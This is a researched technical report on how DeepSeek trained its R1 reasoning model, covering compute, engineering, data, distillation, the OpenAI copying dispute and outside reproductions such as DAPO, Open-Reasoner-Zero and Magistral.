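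These are outsiders' estimates, and the H100s are in dispute. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the export ban, but Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek first acknowledged owning A100s in the *Nature* supplement. Patel and colleagues say High-Flyer bought 10,000 of them in 2021, before any restrictions.

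If DeepSeek did have 10,000 H800s, the chips could have supplied about 31 million GPU hours in the 130 days between o1's announcement and R1's release. The final runs for V3 and R1 together used 2.9 million, or 9% of that. Trading and serving customers would have used some of the rest, but would still have left a lot for trial and error.

Patel and colleagues also suggested that the January preprint gave no compute figure because the true figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than people believed. The later figure of 512 GPUs does not support this, at least for the final runs. The experiments that led to those runs may have used far more, and DeepSeek has not published a total.

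Someone who already had V3-Base, the problems, working software and the right settings could repeat the final runs for roughly $294,000. Developing the training recipe cost more, but only DeepSeek knows how much more.

### Software for a 671-billion-parameter model

V3-Base is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Each token passes through only 37 billion parameters, which keeps the computing per token low, but the hardware still has to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory. DeepSeek's published example for running R1 uses 16 H800s, and training takes much more memory.

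Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the same GPUs have to alternate between generating text and training on it. DeepSeek's software divided this work into four parts.

Copies of the current model first generated the attempts. DeepSeek spread the model's experts over many machines and duplicated the busiest ones so that no single machine held up the others. V3 had learned during pretraining to predict more than one token ahead, and DeepSeek used this to generate text faster, which shortened the wait for the longest attempts. The model drafts several tokens with little computation, checks them all in one pass, and keeps those it would have generated anyway.

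The system then loads the earlier copy of the model that GRPO uses in its penalty, along with any reward models, and runs them on the finished attempts. Ordinary programs check the answers and execute the code. These checks need no GPU memory but can be slow, so DeepSeek ran them at the same time as the other work.

In the last part, the model learns from the attempts. They vary widely in length, and padding them all to the same length would waste computation, so the software packs them into fixed-size blocks. After each part that uses the GPUs, the software moves models that are no longer needed to ordinary memory or disk to make room for the next part.

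Much of this relied on engineering that DeepSeek had already done for V3. According to Patel and colleagues, the H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other GPUs more slowly. For V3, DeepSeek had written a scheduling method that hides most of this delay by computing and communicating at the same time, and it used the method again when training R1.

Another inherited technique helped with long chains of thought. When a language model writes a token, it looks back at stored numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, and for a long text these take up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one short vector per token instead,

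c = W·h,

where h is the model's internal representation of the token and W is a learned matrix that compresses it. Two more learned matrices turn c back into keys and values when the model needs them. Patel and colleagues put the memory saving at about 93%, which would let the same memory hold around 15 times as much text. DeepSeek had introduced the technique in V2 in May 2024, four months before o1, and it suited a training run in which one attempt could reach 65,536 tokens. A rival without this kind of engineering would have needed more hardware or more time to carry out the same recipe.

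### Problems and ways to check them

DeepSeek considered reliable checking of answers one of the main conditions for R1-Zero's success. Checking is fairly easy for mathematics problems with known answers, but programming contest websites keep their test cases private. DeepSeek therefore had to make its own tests for the 5,151 problems it collected from Codeforces and the 2,504 from AtCoder.

DeepSeek asked an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write programs that generate test inputs, including some too large for a slow solution to process in time. It then ran solutions that people had submitted to programming contests. It discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, and from the rest chose tests that known incorrect solutions failed. This requires a large archive of correct and incorrect submissions, and a team without one could reward programs that only appear to work.

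The final stage of R1's training, which covered general requests, needed still more data. DeepSeek built the helpfulness judge from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. The safety judge needed 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Having a public chatbot also helped, because some of the helpfulness prompts came from users who had agreed to share their data, according to the methods section of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

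V3 and the R1 series also helped to train each other. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had used reasoning from an R1-series model in V3's post-training. V3 rewrote some of R1's training examples and judged others. V3's score of 39.2% on AIME 2024, far above GPT-4o's 9.3%, was therefore partly due to training on a reasoning model's output, and the gap between V3 and R1 understates the effect of R1's reasoning training.

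### How strong the base model had to be

Reinforcement learning failed to improve the AIME scores of the first two models DeepSeek tried, one with 7 billion parameters and the other a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and could not use the extra text to reason more accurately. DeepSeek then moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and all improved substantially. It advised other researchers to test the method on large enough models.

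Total size is only a rough guide here. The 671-billion-parameter model uses 37 billion parameters per token, not many more than the 32-billion-parameter model, which uses all 32 billion. A 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model described elsewhere in the supplement uses only 2.4 billion. If the failed experiment used that model, then the 16-billion-parameter model was in effect the smaller of the two small models.

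Part of the explanation is that GRPO gets no accuracy signal from a question on which all 16 attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of the 16 does is

1 − (1 − p)^16.

R1-Zero scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of its training. On a question with that success rate, a model that makes 16 attempts has a 93% chance of getting at least one right. The chance falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to 1.6% at 0.1%. If each update used 32 questions of equal difficulty, the model would get at least one right answer on about 30 of them at the 15.6% rate, on five at 1%, and on one every two updates at 0.1%. Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, so a weak model gets more right answers than the lowest figures suggest, but it learns least from the problems that call for long reasoning.

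Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, makes the same argument in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Kambhampati says the base model must already be a decent guesser, and training then turns one of its likelier guesses into its first choice. Epoch AI likewise argued that a better base model makes early rewards more frequent, and so R1 depended on the work DeepSeek had put into V3.

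A shortage of rewards does not fully explain the small models' results. Their answers got longer, which suggests that training was changing them, but the longer answers were no better. Seven billion parameters is not always too few, since Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained specially for mathematics, did improve under plain reinforcement learning. Success seems to depend on how well the base model can already do the task, which depends on its pretraining data as well as its size.

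### Copying R1 compared with learning from scratch

DeepSeek used Qwen2.5-32B to test whether a mid-sized model does better with reinforcement learning or imitation. It first applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using mathematics, programming and science problems. Separately, it fine-tuned the same base model on the 800,000 samples it had assembled for R1, without any reinforcement learning afterwards. It compared both resulting models with Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview.

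| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 60.0% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 54.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 41.9% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test. On AIME the difference is nearly eight questions out of 30, which is too large to put down to chance. Even with a majority vote over 64 tries, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 60.0%, below the distilled model's score from a single try.

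Much smaller distilled models also did well. One with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on AIME, higher than the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Both had an advantage because they started from Alibaba's mathematics models. Even so, the results suggest that small models can carry out long reasoning, and that they struggled in DeepSeek's early experiments because they had to discover it by trial and error.

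More parameters did not guarantee a better result. A distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the distilled Qwen model with 32 billion.

The distilled models took little computing to train only because R1 already existed. Their training examples depended on the computing that had gone into V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond existing limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

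Fine-tuning alone produced a 25-point gain, which supports OpenAI's commercial reason for hiding o1's reasoning. It also makes it reasonable to ask whether DeepSeek copied o1 this way.

### OpenAI's accusation and DeepSeek's reply

On 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* the same week that it had proof, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*.

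Neither Sacks nor OpenAI disclosed specific evidence at the time, as O'Brien and Chan (2025) noted in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported that OpenAI declined to give *Fortune* details. OpenAI said only that companies in China and elsewhere were "constantly trying to distill" leading American models, and that it had worked with Microsoft to detect such attempts and close the accounts involved. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating DeepSeek. Nolan noted that OpenAI might struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without DeepSeek's internal data.

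Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, meanwhile said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement does not contradict the accusation, since a company can work out a method itself and still train on a competitor's text. But it is strong evidence that DeepSeek found those ideas independently, because OpenAI had a commercial interest in making DeepSeek look like an imitator.

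The accusation did not specify which outputs DeepSeek had allegedly used or at what stage, and the evidence differs for each possibility.

The most serious possibility is that DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning. OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought, but Nolan suggested that o1's visible step-by-step responses might have been enough to help, and the Shanghai team had already trained a model on long solutions from o1-mini. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The best support for this claim is R1-Zero, which scored 77.9% on AIME without any fine-tuning on worked examples. If DeepSeek described that run accurately, R1-Zero's training had no stage at which o1's reasoning could have been introduced.

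DeepSeek has acknowledged that V3-Base was also trained on web pages containing text from OpenAI's models, but it denied intentionally adding any such text in the last phase of pretraining. V3-Base's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, two months before o1-preview's release, so the text must have come from older models. It may have made V3-Base better at guessing answers, but it could not have included examples of o1's reasoning.

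DeepSeek's statements don't clearly cover the general examples used to fine-tune R1, some of which came from V3's own fine-tuning data. Its denial to the referees was about reasoning examples, and its statement about intentional use was about pretraining. Patel and colleagues believed that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models, but did not specify which data. If the general examples included OpenAI's outputs, those outputs would have affected R1's style and everyday usefulness more than its mathematics, where R1-Zero had already done about as well as R1.

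Outsiders cannot check any of this directly, because DeepSeek has not released its training data. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company zero on disclosure of how it acquires data. The report quotes DeepSeek as saying that V3-Base used "exclusively" plain web pages and e-books, but also that the company licenses proprietary datasets from third parties. The second statement may refer to other models or other stages of training, but DeepSeek has not made that clear. A critical commentary on the *Nature* paper, which the commentator discusses in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, also objected to the paper's opaque account of the training data.

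Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, was more satisfied and told Gibney that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That is a modest standard, since readers of most publications have to take the authors' word about their data.

### A test on a model older than o1

DeepSeek also had experimental evidence from Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that predates o1. DeepSeek had improved the model by reinforcement learning alone and tested the result on two years of AIME problems.

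| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own fine-tuned version | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek's version, reinforcement learning only | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The AIME 2025 scores are more informative because Alibaba released the model months before that exam. The gain of 13.5 points is almost as large as on the 2024 exam. DeepSeek compared its version with Alibaba's fine-tuned model, not the base model, so the scores do not show exactly how much the reinforcement learning added. Still, reinforcement learning with no examples from o1 produced a better mathematical model than Alibaba's conventional post-training had.

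DeepSeek's wording doesn't make clear whether it ran the experiment before o1 came out or only used a Qwen model that did. If it ran the experiment before o1, DeepSeek had plain reinforcement learning working on competition mathematics before it saw OpenAI's results, and the 130 days measure how long it took to scale that method up. Otherwise, DeepSeek could have run the experiment at any time up to the *Nature* paper's publication, perhaps to answer the accusation.

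The AIME 2025 scores do not show when the model was trained. They must date from February 2025 or later, but DeepSeek could have tested an older model on the new exam. Unless DeepSeek publishes dated training records, it is safer to assume only that the model came before o1.

Either way, the test is good evidence that this kind of training does not need o1's outputs. It is weaker evidence about V3-Base. The score of 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, and some of that gap could in principle come from what V3-Base learned from web pages containing text by OpenAI's models. Qwen2-Math-7B may also have been trained on similar pages. A stricter test would start from a base model trained only on text written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although such a model might be too weak at mathematics for the training to get started.

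Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Gibney that it was impossible to be completely sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough not to need them, because other laboratories had by then tried it. He said the evidence was "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning could produce very high performance.

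## How others rebuilt R1 from its published recipe

DeepSeek took 130 days to match o1 without knowing how OpenAI had trained it. It then released R1's method along with the model, so the following months show how fast a published method spreads. Outsiders had small versions running within days, but it took them until March 2025 to match the score DeepSeek had reported for reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model. In June, the French company Mistral came close to R1-Zero's AIME score using its own training software.

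### What DeepSeek published and what it left out

In its January preprint, DeepSeek explained how to train a reasoning model, which many teams had gotten wrong the previous autumn. The preprint named GRPO as the algorithm, described the rewards for accuracy and format, and set out the stages of R1's training. DeepSeek also released the weights, so others could test its models or train on their output.

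DeepSeek did not release its training problems, fine-tuning examples or code. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the reproductions, also listed the training configurations as missing. These settings include the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, and the maximum length of an attempt. Poor choices can stall or ruin a training run. The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* gives many of the settings, including a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for R1-Zero, but the teams described below had to find their own.

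### Small experiments in January 2025

The cheapest test was TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley. A team led by Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student, trained a model on Countdown, a number puzzle from a television game show. Given the numbers 3, 7, 25 and 50 and a target of 96, a player could answer 50 + 25 + 3 × 7. A short program can check any answer, so the puzzle provides a verifiable reward. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the team started with Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it with PPO, the algorithm that GRPO was designed to simplify.

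The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the team put the cost at under $30, and quoted Pan as saying "it just works". The headline is too broad, because TinyZero reproduced R1-Zero's way of learning on a single puzzle, which is little evidence about mathematics or programming in general. DeepSeek's own small models had failed to improve on AIME, where a weak model rarely finds a right answer to learn from. Countdown is probably easier to solve by luck, which would explain why a 3-billion-parameter model could start learning.

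SimpleRL, from a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used real mathematics problems. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics base model, on 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset. The model attempted each problem eight times, and its only reward came from rules that checked the result. Its score rose from 52.4% to 77.2% on MATH and from 16.7% to 33.3% on AIME 2024.

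Their post's most useful comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 8,000 problems. The base model averaged 30.2% across five mathematics tests, the fine-tuned version 26.5% and the reinforcement-learning version 48.8%. Alibaba's own fine-tuned model, which used 2.5 million examples and a 72-billion-parameter reward model, averaged 43.8%. The AIME gain is less certain than the average gain because it amounts to only five questions out of 30. Every AIME score in the post also corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, which suggests the models attempted each question only once.

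SimpleRL appeared on 25 January, five days after R1. Zeng and colleagues wrote that they had finished many of the experiments before R1's release and had "independently converged" on a similar approach, with PPO in place of GRPO, so the five-day gap does not measure how long the recipe took to spread. By January 2025, at least one university group had arrived at plain reinforcement learning with checked answers after o1 but without DeepSeek's paper. This supports the view that the method was within reach once people knew that o1 worked. R1 then gave the group evidence that the same approach worked on a very large model.

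### Open-Reasoner-Zero matches DeepSeek's 32B result

DeepSeek's experiment on Qwen2.5-32B was a harder target, having reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning alone. The base model was public, so others could start from the same model. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, reached 48.1% with 129,000 problems, mostly mathematics. They released their code, settings, training data and model weights.

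Their recipe was simpler than DeepSeek's in most respects. A right answer scored 1 and anything else scored 0. They gave no reward for format, which the base model picked up quickly without one. They also dropped the penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model, because training went better without it. But they used PPO, which required training a value model as well.

PPO works well here only with one unusual setting. Write R for the final reward and V(t) for the value model's prediction of it before token t. PPO calculates the advantage of token t, which decides how strongly training reinforces it, by adding up the later changes in the prediction:

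A(t) = δ(t) + λ·δ(t+1) + λ²·δ(t+2) + …,

where δ(t) = V(t+1) − V(t), and the last term compares R with the final prediction. When λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave A(t) = R − V(t), the actual reward minus the expected one. With λ = 0.95, a value PPO users often choose, the last term reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. In a chain of several thousand tokens, the early ones would learn almost entirely from the value model's guesses. Hu and colleagues compared the two settings and found that 0.95 made training unstable. DeepSeek had also needed to tune PPO before it came close to GRPO.

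*Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports using a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but its run generated nearly twice as many attempts. Each of its 1,200 steps used 64 attempts at each of 128 problems, or 8,192 attempts, for a total of about 9.8 million. DeepSeek's run had a little over 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5 million. The amount of computing also depends on how long the attempts were, and Hu and colleagues published no GPU hours or costs.

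Training on 7,500 MATH problems soon stopped improving the score, while training on larger and more varied sets kept improving it. The starting model may have mattered more than the amount of data. Even with the large dataset, the 7-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero, built on Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, reached only 17.9% on AIME, about what SimpleRL's mathematics model scored before any reinforcement learning.

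### DAPO and the missing know-how

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, aimed for the same 47% but kept GRPO, so their work is the closest thing to a test of DeepSeek's description. The team, from Tsinghua University, the University of Hong Kong and TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, published its system on 17 March 2025, 56 days after R1. Their first run, with plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, reached 30%. They traced the shortfall to several faults in the training and fixed them one at a time.

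| Version | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | |
| + ignoring attempts that hit the length limit | 36% | 6 |
| + a higher upper clipping limit | 38% | 2 |
| + a gradual penalty for length | 41% | 3 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% | 1 |
| + replacing questions that teach nothing | 50% | 8 |
| DeepSeek's run on the same base model | 47% | |

Yu and colleagues count these as four changes, because the first and third rows of gains both deal with attempts that run too long.

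**Long attempts.** Every training run sets a maximum length, and software usually marks an attempt that reaches it as wrong. This can penalize reasoning that was sound but unfinished. Leaving these attempts out of the update raised the score by six points. Yu and colleagues then added a penalty that grows gradually as an attempt nears the limit. An attempt of up to 16,384 tokens loses nothing, and over the next 4,096 tokens the penalty rises linearly from 0 to 1. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1 before the penalty, so a correct attempt of 18,432 tokens, halfway through that range, scores 0.5.

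**Clipping.** With the usual clipping limit of ε = 0.2, GRPO gives no further credit once a token is 1.2 times as likely as before. A token with a probability of 0.9 can still rise to 1, but one with a probability of 0.01, which might be the "wait" that starts a useful correction, can only reach 0.012. In the experiments, the model's choices quickly narrowed until its attempts at a question were nearly identical, a failure called entropy collapse (entropy measures how spread out the choices are). Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one unchanged. With this change, a token that gained the maximum every round would climb from 1% to 50% in 16 rounds instead of 22.

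DeepSeek set ε to 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, fifty times the usual value. It may have used another value for the 32-billion-parameter run, but few teams would have tried 10 without a hint.

**Token weights.** The usual version of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens within each attempt, then over the attempts. In a group with one attempt of 1,000 tokens and another of 10,000, each attempt gets half the weight, so a token in the long one counts for a tenth as much as a token in the short one. The model then learns too little from a good long solution and is penalized too little for thousands of tokens of repetition. *DAPO* averages over all the tokens in the group instead. This added only one point to the score, but it made training more stable and stopped answers from growing needlessly long.

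As training goes on, the model gets every attempt right on more of the questions, and it learns nothing from these under GRPO. Fewer questions in each batch then contribute, and the updates become noisier. Yu and colleagues kept drawing questions until they had a full batch that the model solved on some attempts but not others. The model had to write more attempts for each update, but training took no longer overall because it needed fewer updates. This change brought the largest gain in the table.

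The gains depend on the order in which the team added the changes, and the smaller gains amount to less than one AIME question. Yu and colleagues also improved the data by making answers easier to check. An answer such as 11 − 2√6 can be written in many ways, so checking it invites errors. They had a language model rewrite each problem so that its answer became a whole number. In this case, the new problem gives the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. The resulting 17,000 problems and the code are public.

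Plain GRPO scored 17 points below DeepSeek's result on AIME, a difference of about five questions. This gap is a rough measure of what a careful reader of the recipe still lacked. Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical details. Part of the gap may instead come from the problems DeepSeek trained its model on, which included programming and science and have not been seen outside the company.

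Teams could close the gap in more than one way. Hu and colleagues matched DeepSeek without raising the clipping limit or replacing uninformative questions. They made one update per batch, so the model being trained was still identical to the one that had written the attempts, and clipping had no effect. They also used PPO, in which the baseline comes from the value model rather than the other attempts in the group, so the model can still learn from a question when all 64 answers are right. A team that lacked DeepSeek's settings could avoid some of the problems by using larger batches, or work out what was going wrong, as the *DAPO* team did. Either way, it needed people who knew what to look for and enough GPUs for repeated runs with a 32-billion-parameter model.

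### Mistral builds its own reasoning model

Mistral announced its first reasoning models in June 2025, about five months after R1. *Magistral* (2025) describes how the company trained the larger one, Magistral Medium, by reinforcement learning without any examples from another reasoning model. Training started from Mistral Medium 3, a chat model that had gone through ordinary post-training.

| Test | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium | R1-Zero (January) | R1 |
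|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 26.8% | 73.6% | 71.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 21.2% | 64.9% | Not listed | 70.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.6% | 70.8% | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.1% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | 28.9% | 47.1% | Not listed | 53.3% |

Magistral Medium performed about as well as R1-Zero but worse than R1. Mistral lists R1 at 70.0% on AIME 2025, whereas DeepSeek reports 75%, so Magistral Medium could be five or ten points behind R1 on that exam.

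The training improvements that ByteDance published in *DAPO* reached another company's product in about three months. Mistral used GRPO with all four changes, and it credits the paper by name for the higher clipping limit and the length penalty. It set the upper limit between 0.26 and 0.28, almost exactly the value in *DAPO*.

Even with the published recipe, Mistral had to do a good deal of work to assemble its training problems. It began with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000. To find problems of suitable difficulty, it had an older model try each one 16 times and removed those the model always failed or nearly always solved. Because a weak model fails many problems that are hard but solvable, Mistral then used the remaining problems to train a 24-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and had this stronger model reassess the difficulty of the whole collection. It also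 removed problems where most of the model's attempts agreed on an answer different from the official one, since the official answer is often wrong in such cases. Another 35,000 problems came from programming contests.

Mistral's software keeps the GPUs that generate answers running all the time. In a simpler system, they would sit idle until the longest answer was finished, which can take five times as long as the shortest. Mistral's system sends them updated parameters in under five seconds, while they are still generating, so a single chain of thought may come from several successive versions of the model. Mistral reported no problems from this.

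*Magistral* also contradicts one of DeepSeek's conclusions. DeepSeek had found that imitation worked far better than reinforcement learning for a 32-billion-parameter model. Mistral ran the same comparison on a 24-billion-parameter model, with Magistral Medium as the teacher, and the two methods scored about the same, at 65.4% for imitation and 65.8% for reinforcement learning. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored 70.7%, and Mistral released the weights of the resulting model as Magistral Small. However, the starting points differed. In a related experiment, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% before any reinforcement learning, while the *DAPO* team's base model began near zero.

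The reinforcement-learning projects compare as follows.

| Project | Published | Starting model | Problems | Compute or cost | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | January 2025 | Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown puzzles | Under $30 | Not comparable |
| SimpleRL | 25 January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 | 8 attempts per problem | 33.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 | About 9.8 million attempts | 48.1% |
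| DAPO | 17 March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | Half of DeepSeek's updates | 50% |
| Magistral Medium | June 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | 73,000 | No cost given | 73.6% |

All but the last started from one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), the SimpleRL group's follow-up study of ten base models, warned that this family may not be representative. Magistral is valuable evidence partly because it started from a different family.

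### Cheap models that copied their reasoning

Some of the best-known "replications" of early 2025 used no reinforcement learning. NovaSky, another Berkeley team, released *Sky-T1* shortly before R1 and claimed performance on a par with o1-preview for less than $450. The team collected 17,000 solutions from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, discarded the wrong ones, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to tidy the format, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the result. Fine-tuning took 19 hours on eight H100 GPUs and raised the model's AIME score from 16.7% to 43.3%, compared with 50.0% for QwQ.

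Sky-T1's $450 cost covered only training on QwQ's outputs, so it doesn't show that anyone had reproduced the reinforcement learning. Sky-T1 scored 56.8% on graduate-level science, compared with 75.2% for o1-preview, so its claimed parity with o1-preview held only on some tests.

R1 produced better training data, and its licence and open weights made it easy to use. The survey by Zhang and colleagues collects results for models trained on several public sets of R1's solutions. All the models below have 32 billion parameters and started from a version of Qwen2.5.

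| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0% |
| Light-R1 | 79,000, in two stages | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | 72.6% |

The first of these is a later version of the dataset in *s1* (2025), which narrowed 59,000 questions down to 1,000. Fine-tuning on those 1,000 examples gave a higher AIME score than Open-Reasoner-Zero or DAPO achieved with millions of attempts, although s1 had the advantage of starting from an instruction-tuned model. Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's distilled model on AIME with a tenth of the data, so by the spring of 2025 outsiders could get the same competition-mathematics score from a public dataset. But Light-R1's examples were all mathematical, while DeepSeek's also included programming, science and general requests. Some of the scores deserve caution, as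 only Light-R1 and one other project in the survey explicitly reported removing test questions from their training data.

### The unfinished full-scale reproduction

The American company Hugging Face started *Open R1* to rebuild everything DeepSeek had not published. It planned to reproduce the distilled models first, then R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, then the whole sequence of stages from base model to R1. It marked the first step as complete on 26 May 2025, 126 days after R1's release. By then it had published 350,000 checked solutions by R1 in mathematics, programming and science. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 52.7% on AIME, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's equivalent in the same test.

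The project also checked DeepSeek's published scores, which almost nobody else had done systematically. Hugging Face reran all six distilled models and got similar results on most tests. The largest difference on AIME was for the 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 63.0% where DeepSeek had reported 70.0%. AIME has only 30 questions, so the score depends a good deal on how many attempts the tester averages, and DeepSeek had not said how many it used for each test.

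A year later, the project's page still marked only the first step as complete and called the project a work in progress. The second and third steps need much more computing power. Distillation at this size fits on a single machine with eight GPUs, while DeepSeek used 512 GPUs for R1-Zero. DeepSeek also has not released all of the software it used for R1-Zero, or any of the problems.

Companies have since run reinforcement learning on other very large models, including a MiniMax model in 2025 with 456 billion parameters, about two-thirds of R1's size. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied the R1-Zero approach to a model with a trillion parameters. These runs leave little doubt that the method works at full scale outside DeepSeek. A strict reproduction would also need public training problems, so that others could repeat it and see which parts of R1's ability came from the data. It is not clear whether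 anyone has done this at R1's size. The largest runs described here with both open data and open code, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, used models about a twentieth as big. Developers also have less reason to attempt it than they had to replicate o1, because anyone can download R1.

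## What the base models could already do before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produced large gains for the compute it used. R1-Zero's training took less than 4% as many GPU hours as V3-Base's pretraining, yet it raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9%. In a smaller run, described in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs, raising the number of AIME questions it solved from five to 13.

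One explanation, called elicitation, is that the base model had already learned to reason during pretraining, and reinforcement learning made it do so reliably. If so, the base model already had a realistic chance, perhaps one in a hundred on each attempt, of solving nearly every problem that the trained model solves. The rival explanation is that reinforcement learning creates new ability, so the trained model solves problems that its base model would fail in any practical number of attempts. The number must be practical because a language model gives every possible text some probability, so with endless attempts it would write any solution by luck.

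If reinforcement learning elicits reasoning that the base model can already do, the expensive part of o1 was its base model. A rival with a comparable base model needs only a way to draw out that reasoning, and if several methods work, keeping one secret won't delay rivals much. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, a better technique could give a model skills that rivals can't get from pretraining, and secrecy would be more effective at protecting a lead. Elicitation can still be worth a lot of money, because customers want the right answer on the first try.

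### Habits that came before the training

DeepSeek had presented R1-Zero's "aha moment", when the model stopped and went back over its work, as emerging during reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues checked whether its base model, V3-Base, already did this. They gave V3-Base and several other base models 500 questions from the MATH training set, then used a keyword list and a language model to look for signs of self-reflection in the answers. They found a fair number in V3-Base's answers. In one about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

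Liu and colleagues also questioned whether R1-Zero's longer answers showed that it was reasoning more. Part of the growth may come from GRPO's token weighting, which penalises long wrong answers too lightly and which the *DAPO* team also changed. Correcting the weighting stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer. DeepSeek's published formula for R1 treats each attempt as a whole, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek's software had this bias.

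Habits like these may determine how much a model gains from training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) ran TinyZero's Countdown training on two base models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both were poor at the puzzle at first, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" examined models' answers for four habits: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. For example, a model working backwards to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, using each number once, might notice that 32 is 8 × 4, then make the 8 from 30 − 25 + 3. Qwen showed all four habits before reinforcement learning, particularly checking and backtracking, and Llama showed them much less. Even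 a Llama model with 70 billion parameters seldom backtracked, so size alone does not produce that habit.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display those habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched Qwen, even when every example solution reached a wrong answer, as long as the solutions displayed the habits. When the examples contained only filler text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35% accuracy, so longer output alone was not enough.

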